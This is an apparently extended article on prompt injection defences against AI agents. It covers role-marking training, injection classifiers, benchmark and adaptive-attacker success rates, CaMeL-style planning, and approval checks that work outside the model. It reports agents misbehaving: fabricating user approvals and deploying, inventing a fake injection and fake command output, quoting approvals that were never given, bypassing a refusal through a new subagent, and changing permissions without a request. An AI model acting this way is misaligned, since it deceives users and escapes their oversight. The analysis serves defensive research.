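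StruQ and SecAlign stopped nearly all simple, handwritten attacks in their original tests. Nasr and colleagues later tested 12 defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, and broke both with adaptive attacks. OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy, covered earlier, has the same ambiguity.

### Marking the source on every token

A role tag appears only at the edges of a message. In a 20,000-token tool result, the model has to retain the information from the opening tag throughout, while the text keeps providing other clues about who might be speaking. ASIDE, a method Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, marks each token instead.

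Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, so that each pair of numbers (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "delete" then has one embedding in an instruction and another in a document. The software applies the rotation, so an attacker who controls only the wording can't choose which embedding the model receives.

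An earlier method, instructional segment embedding, marks each token's role by adding a learned vector for that role to the token's embedding. Kariyappa and Suh suggested in 2025 that the role signal should be added at every layer, since a signal added only at the input can weaken as it passes through the model.

ASIDE gives the clearest evidence that a defence can work through role perception. Zverev and colleagues trained their models on ordinary examples of instructions and data, without any attacks, and the models still resisted injections better than versions with normal embeddings. They had no attacks to memorise, so the improvement presumably came from the mark on each token. However, the models were fairly small, and the tests used fixed sets of attacks. The mark also only makes a token's source easier to read, and the probe experiments showed that a model can hold readable information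 about a role without acting on it.

The mark can't be more accurate than the harness that assigns it. If a harness filed a timer's message under the user role, the whole message would get the user's mark. An article that Maria pastes into her message would also get her mark, including any instructions in it that she hasn't read.

### Classifiers that inspect tool results

Developers can also leave the model as it is and have a separate classifier check what it reads. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. (They are unrelated to the role probes that Ye and colleagues use.) In auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic adds another classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both checks.

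A classifier that reads only tool results doesn't need to distinguish roles. It has to recognise attacks from their content. It may protect the user very well without helping the model tell who is speaking. That would be enough if the defence only had to keep attackers out, but Tom's note would probably pass the classifier, and the agent could still make its own mistake.

### How often injections succeed now

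Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, collects attacks by holding public competitions. In one competition, whose results it published in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Gray Swan took attacks from its competitions that worked across many models and turned them into a benchmark of 37 scenarios.

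Anthropic published results on this benchmark for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, without Anthropic's injection classifiers:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

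Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it controlled a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools.

Other developers have caught up since. Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December, shows attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks for two Gemini 4 models, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Some open-weight models remain easy to hijack. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was hijacked 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1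 Pro. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for instructions. If he is right, attackers are succeeding by making models misjudge the source of the text, much as Ye and colleagues would expect.

A model's score depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. In July, Anthropic put Opus 5 at 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and Fable 5 at 2.8%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. By September, their scores were 4.8% and 6.5%. In between, Gray Swan had updated the benchmark, and Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A model that reliably identified tool output should have scored about the same on both sets of attacks. However, the new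 attacks may not explain the whole increase, because some requests in the later test went to an older model.

### An attacker that learns

Fixed sets of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this, citing Nasr and colleagues. It also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, which it has also trained on. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many tries.

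Gray Swan has also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rates below are for models with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

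The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from a second model, so they are misleading without a breakdown by model. Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against misuse in cybersecurity, and when a request triggers it, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. About 64% of requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8. Without injection classifiers, every successful attack was on one of those requests, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The cybersecurity safeguard therefore increased the risk from prompt injection, because it sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack.

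Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Fable 5.2 still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but Help Net Security reports that it had about 60% fewer of these blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If blocks are also rarer under attack, fewer injections should reach Opus 4.8.

Some attacks still succeed against Fable 5.1. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic found four successful attacks in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself. In a test of browser use, with 110 environments not used in its training, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards. Older models were answering in 21 of those cases. The other eight succeeded against Fable 5.1, about 0.9% of the attempts it handled. With auto mode on, none of the attacks succeeded, but the attackers had developed them against Opus 4.7 and had no chance to adjust them to auto mode.

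### Do these numbers support the memorisation claim?

The results for Sonnet 5 support this best. With reasoning switched off, attackers' success rate against it rose from 0.15% under the earlier version of Shade to 40.30% under the stronger one. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from four to all 40. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model in the earlier test, so that result reflects Sonnet 5 alone. The scenarios were the same in both tests and the commands still arrived in tool results, so Sonnet 5 had apparently been resisting the particular attacks that the earlier Shade produced.

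Sonnet 5 may have memorised those attacks, or it might judge the source from style and other clues, as the role probes suggest that some open models do. In the second case, the stronger Shade might have learned to fake those clues better. Under either explanation, the model doesn't reliably use the tag to tell who is speaking, so the results are clearer evidence against dependable role perception than for memorisation.

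Fable 5.1, however, seems to have learned something in training that carries over to new cases. It gave in to none of the 2,826 attempts it faced from an attacker able to break 38 of the 40 scenarios, whereas a model that had only memorised attacks should have given in to some. It also resisted nearly all the browser attacks in unfamiliar environments.

But the cybersecurity safeguard determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered. An injected command to run a suspicious program is likely to trigger that safeguard, so the most dangerous attacks may have gone to Opus 4.8, leaving Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones. Gray Swan also trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the newer ones. An attack can fail on a new model just because the attack was developed against a different one. Gray Swan sees this in its competitions, where models that people attacked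 directly usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that nobody targeted.

A fairer test would train Shade against Fable 5.1 itself, with the cybersecurity safeguard switched off. Anthropic could do this, but outside testers can't, because the company now requires them to leave its blocking classifiers on. Anthropic could also take the harmless commands from failed attacks and send them again under a user tag. Harmful commands wouldn't work for this test, because a model should refuse some requests whoever makes them. If Fable 5.1 carried out the harmless commands under the user tag but ignored them in a tool result, it would be using their source, whereas refusing them in both places would mean it was recognising the attack.

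The classifiers' effect also varies widely. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but its rate against Sonnet 5 fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%. They made no difference in a test of computer use, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. One plausible reason is that the attacks that get past a well-trained model are often those that look least like attacks, which makes them hard for a classifier to detect too.

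### Commands that never pass through the filter

None of these defences would have stopped Dwyer's agent from publishing his uncorrected article. A classifier on tool results checks text that comes in from outside, but the agent wrote "Please deploy" in its own turn. A developer could extend the classifier to everything the model writes, but "Please deploy" is an ordinary, polite instruction of a kind that users send all the time, and a classifier that judges content can't detect that the agent wrote it instead of the user.

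The training methods miss the error for a similar reason. StruQ has one channel for instructions and one for data, and the agent's own earlier output belongs in neither. SecAlign's examples put the unwanted instruction in the data, so they don't train the model to ignore an approval it wrote itself. Wallace and colleagues' original examples also concerned messages from other people and text from tools.

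Developers could adapt some of these methods. StruQ's filter deletes reserved tokens from documents, and a harness could do the same to the model's output, which would have helped with the unescaped tags in Cursor. For preference training, a developer could build examples in which the agent asks a question, writes "Yes, go ahead" under its own tag, and then has to choose between acting and waiting for the user. An ASIDE-style rotation could mark the model's own words differently from those of users and tools. ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, so researchers would first have to find out whether a model can learn another category without losing the benefit.

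The check on outgoing actions in auto mode is different because it can stop a deployment whatever led the agent to attempt it. It blocked the agent that wrote to a subagent in its user's name. The check doesn't correct the agent's belief about who gave the order, so it belongs with the controls in the next section.

### Attacks that nobody made

An agent can also invent an attacker. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, therealjhuber describes a session on 30 May 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.8 reported a prompt injection that had never happened. He was building an app with Claude Code, which wrote the changes, and OpenAI's Codex, which reviewed them.

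In a description of a change for the project's records, Claude wrote that a file it had read contained an injected instruction to create an alias, a shortcut for a command. It added that it had checked the real file, had run nothing, and was mentioning the matter "for awareness". Two minutes later, before publishing the description, it searched for any such text, found none, and admitted that it had made the attack up.

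At 2.51 Claude reported the attack again, telling the user that it had found the instruction in a saved review from Codex. It quoted a command that would have made future commits skip their safety checks and asked him how to proceed. He chose to investigate the injection first, then became suspicious and asked whether it was real. Claude searched the files again and said that it had hallucinated the whole thing. He then asked for a handover document with no hallucinations, but Claude included an invented command output, which it caught on rereading.

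This is close to the opposite of an invented approval. In both cases the agent responded to a message that nobody sent, but Dwyer's agent attributed it to its user and obeyed, while this one attributed it to an attacker and refused. Refusing is safer, but the user still had to make a decision about an event that hadn't occurred, and someone who has dealt with several false reports may ignore a true one.

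The evidence is one user's account of one session. Claude narrated much of that account and extracted the quotations from its own transcript, which is a weakness when the subject is Claude's unreliability. It made its second admission only after the user questioned the report. Invention is still by far the most likely explanation, because Claude withdrew the first report without prompting, the supposed attack moved from one file to another between reports, and the searches found nothing.

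### Could training for suspicion be responsible?

Developers train their models on many injections and reward them for resisting. A model might learn from this that tool results often contain attacks and that reporting them is rewarded. If false reports were rarely penalised during training, the model might then report injections that don't exist. This is plausible, but no published evidence shows that it has happened.

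therealjhuber has a different explanation. His agent's operating manual was full of warnings about prompt injection, and the harness inserted it again at every turn. He thinks the agent was confused and reached for the story that its input had made most available. The session was also very long, the harness had condensed its history repeatedly, and some tools were returning unreliable or empty output. Other users had reported that Opus 4.8 sometimes makes up tool results when the real ones come back empty. A general habit of filling gaps, with a manual to suggest the content, would be enough to produce what he saw.

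The invented output in the handover document supports his account. It had nothing to do with an attack, so training for suspicion can't explain it, and whatever does explain it could also explain the other invented outputs. Suspicion would also more naturally lead an agent to misread a harmless instruction in a real file as an attack. Here there was no instruction to misread, so the agent would have had to become so ready to find attacks that it invented the text itself.

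He had used Opus 4.7 on the project for about ten days before switching to Opus 4.8, and he reports no invented attacks from that period. The difference could equally be due to a change in training between the two versions or to the length of the session, since he noticed more errors as the session went on.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would replay long sessions that contain no injections and return an occasional empty tool result. The manual would warn repeatedly about prompt injection in half of the replays, and just as often about something else, such as running over budget, in the other half. If the agent invented attacks after one manual and budget problems after the other, the content would be coming from the manual. If it still invented attacks after the budget manual, training would be the better explanation. The developer could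 check this by running the same replays on versions of the model saved before and after its training against injections.

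## Can permission be checked outside the model?

Training and filters are meant to stop an agent from being wrong about who gave an order. Developers can also put a check between the agent and its tools, so that a mistaken agent still can't delete or publish anything without permission. The main difficulty is deciding what the check should accept as permission, and computer scientists have worked on a version of that problem since the 1970s.

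### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had separate permission from Tymshare to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

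Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources. It could write to the customer's files because the customer ran it, and to its own directory because Tymshare had given it permission. But it had no way to state which authority it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had access to that file.

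An agent logged in as Maria is in much the same position. It works for her, but it also reads Tom's notes, web pages and its own earlier text. Every command it runs carries her login, so the file server can't distinguish a deletion she asked for from one she didn't.

This can go wrong without an attacker. Vivek Vuppala, who builds business AI products, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that files requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself.

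Unlike the compiler, an agent can also invent the instruction it carries out. Narrow permissions still help, because an agent that can only read a folder can't delete files from it, no matter who it believes asked. But Maria's agent sometimes needs to delete files, so limiting its permissions can't show whether she asked it to this time.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, applies capabilities to prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

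1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the email in a variable. The privileged model never reads the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. An instruction hidden in the email might make it return the wrong address, but can't add a step to the program.
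4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, as does anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to these records. It might send the reminder if the address is on a trusted list and otherwise ask the user.

In 2023, Willison proposed the split between two models. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could still change the address and receive whatever the assistant sent, so CaMeL also tracks values and checks policies.

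The privileged model can't attribute Tom's note to Maria because it never reads the note. It also writes the whole plan at once, so it has no later turn in which to fabricate her approval and act on it. But the plan can still go beyond what Maria requested. If she asked the model to tidy the folder, it might include a deletion, and CaMeL would treat that step as part of her request unless someone had written a policy about deletions.

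*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The tests used no policies, so the results show only what isolated planning achieves. Across 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, though the attacks did not adapt to the models.

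CaMeL also lowered the agents' completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent could not tell that it needed a step until it had seen a tool's result. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

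### When data becomes a command again

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that agents each protected by CaMeL can be unsafe together. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A subagent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinator included the summary in its message to a second subagent, which handled notifications. That subagent treated the whole message as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

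The injected text became a command just because one agent passed it to another. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message to a subagent into an instruction, which can't depend on any tool result, and a set of values that the subagent's planner can't read. No attack succeeded against it, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

Agents that control a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for agents with ordinary tools, and the system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Of the 109 test tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection,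 the protected agent completed 57% when it had five attempts and 28% when it had one. An attacker still can't add an action to the plan, but can influence which branch runs, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice that the agent expects to close.

CaMeL's tracking can also miss indirect influence, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) showed in *The LLMbda Calculus*. If an untrusted email determines which branch of a program runs, the interpreter may still label a value that depends on that choice as trusted.

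Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the entire plan before any of it runs. For example, a company might require its incident response team to approve any step that cuts a computer off from the network:

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))

The software converts the plan into a model of every path it could take, searches for a path that breaks the rule, and sends any it finds back to the planner for repair. Without this check, CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached the isolation step, perhaps after hours of work. But the rule can only ensure that the plan includes an approval step, so something else has to establish that a person actually approved.

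### Approval to delete a job

Suppose an agent running an experiment on a shared cluster tries to delete a job to free capacity, and the cluster requires the user's approval. The simplest check is to require the agent to quote that approval. Fable 5.1 passed a check of roughly this kind by quoting words its user had never written.

A stronger check holds the deletion until the user responds through an interface the agent can't control. The interface shows the job's number, name and owner. When the user presses a button, it records who approved, when the approval expires, and a fingerprint of the exact action:

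h = SHA-256(tool, arguments, user, session)

The function SHA-256 turns the description of the action into a short code. If the agent changes 4471 to 4472, the code changes and the approval no longer matches. The check also marks each approval as used, so the agent can't reuse it.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, state the two conditions behind this design, neither of which the quotation meets. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

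| Error | Quoted approval | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents the user's approval | Passes, because the agent supplies the quotation | Stopped, because nobody pressed the button |
| The agent credits a colleague's note to the user | Passes, because the agent quotes the note | Stopped, because the note isn't an approval event |
| The user approves, but has no right to delete the job | Passes | Stopped only if the check also looks up who may delete it |

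A developer could improve the text check by searching the user's messages for the quotation. This would catch an invented sentence only if the harness had labelled every message correctly. Claude Code mislabelled timer messages until Anthropic relabelled them.

Neither check stops an agent that misreads the scope of a genuine approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster for the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The agent could truthfully quote the user's words to the text check. Under the stronger check, the user might see job 4471, assume the agent had found the right one, and approve the deletion. The record would be genuine and match the action exactly, but the agent would still delete the wrong job.

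The recorded approval stops the agent from using permission for job 4471 to delete job 4472, but it can't stop a related action that needs no approval. If the agent treats deleting the job's saved results as part of deleting the job, and the cluster lets it delete files without approval, the check never runs. A button that approves similar future actions also brings back the problem, because the user can't see each action the approval will cover.

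The wording on the approval screen also matters. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse proposed actions. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when they read a card that trusted software had built from the action itself. In one case, the agent described an email to the user's boss but left out a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description and refused it when they read the card. With the cards, the models also refused 16% of harmless actions, mostly because the test used placeholder text that looked wrong. The study had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how much a better card would help people.

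Many existing tools don't meet this design. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether someone could change an action after it was approved, and four allowed this.

Records that an agent can't forge help with other errors too. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt for every tool call with a key the model doesn't have. These receipts expose tool results that the model made up. Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026) ties each incoming message to a verified person, which should stop impostors like the researcher who copied an owner's display name and opened a new private channel with the agent.

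### Passing permission between systems

The cluster may belong to another company, which needs to know both who is asking and what the user allowed. Two existing standards cover this. OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent act for a user under the agent's own identity, so both appear in the log. Rich Authorization Requests let software request permission for one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard, instead of broad access. As Biometric Update notes, neither standard specifies what a user may delegate. The organisation must decide that, and the system receiving the request must enforce it.

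In practice, many people give an agent their own password. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in August 2026 that sharing credentials undermines accountability, because no one can then tell from a log whether the agent or the person acted. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

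### A classifier instead of a click

Asking a person to approve every action is slow, so some harnesses use another model to check actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced such a system in March. Harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead automatically. A classifier checks riskier ones, and a separate filter checks tool results.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or any tool results. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. This should also protect against invented approvals. In Dwyer's case, the classifier would have read a request to list typos followed by a deployment, without the "Please deploy" that the agent wrote in between. But if the harness had mislabelled that sentence as the user's, the classifier would have treated it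 as real permission.

The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so if the user never mentioned job 4471, it can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. Subagents need an extra check because, to a subagent, the parent agent's instructions look like a user's. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the harness can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request.

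A fast version of the classifier screens each action, and anything it flags goes to a slower version that reasons before giving a verdict. In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This is the same misreading of scope that a recorded approval can't prevent.

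### Manual approval against auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people approving actions manually. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent had done, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did harm of level 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

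These figures show that manual approval often fails to prevent serious harm that nobody asked for. They don't show how often such harm occurs in either mode, because they are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety system flagged 0.1% of manual sessions and 0.3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates.

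The comparison wasn't randomised either. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have been doing different work. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The grading also doesn't distinguish an agent that invented an approval from one that interpreted a real approval too broadly, so the figures can't show which of these errors auto mode prevents.

A controlled study gives better evidence that the classifier catches dangerous commands more reliably than people do. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than they would at work. And because the commands were so plainly dangerous,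 the study didn't test the harder judgement of whether a real permission covers an action.

### Approving without reading

The testers' results support the common objection that people stop reading approval prompts. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A recorded click proves that a person pressed the button, but not that they understood what they were approving.

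Asking users for permission less often may help. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they prefer a different method rather than for safety, but the rejections suggest that people do read the plans. CaMeL suits this kind of approval because it produces the whole plan before anything runs.

The opposite objection is that strict rules prevent the open-ended work people use agents for. The paper Willison discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) openly accepts this limitation, describing designs that deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". For example, an agent looking for a software fault can't plan every step in advance, because each result determines what to try next.

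A classifier leaves the agent free to change course, but it will sometimes be wrong. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That argument is weaker when there is no attacker, because an agent that has misremembered an approval isn't searching for a weakness in the classifier. Stopping most such errors is still quite useful. However, some agents do look for another route after a refusal, as Fable 5.1 did when it started a new subagent. Auto mode limits this by returning control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

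Developers can combine the two kinds of check according to how much harm an action could do. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems. On the accountancy firm's shared drive, a classifier could check the agent's actions as it read and sorted files, but Maria would have to approve a list of the exact files before the agent deleted any. She might then get one prompt in an afternoon instead of 50, and would be more likely to read it.
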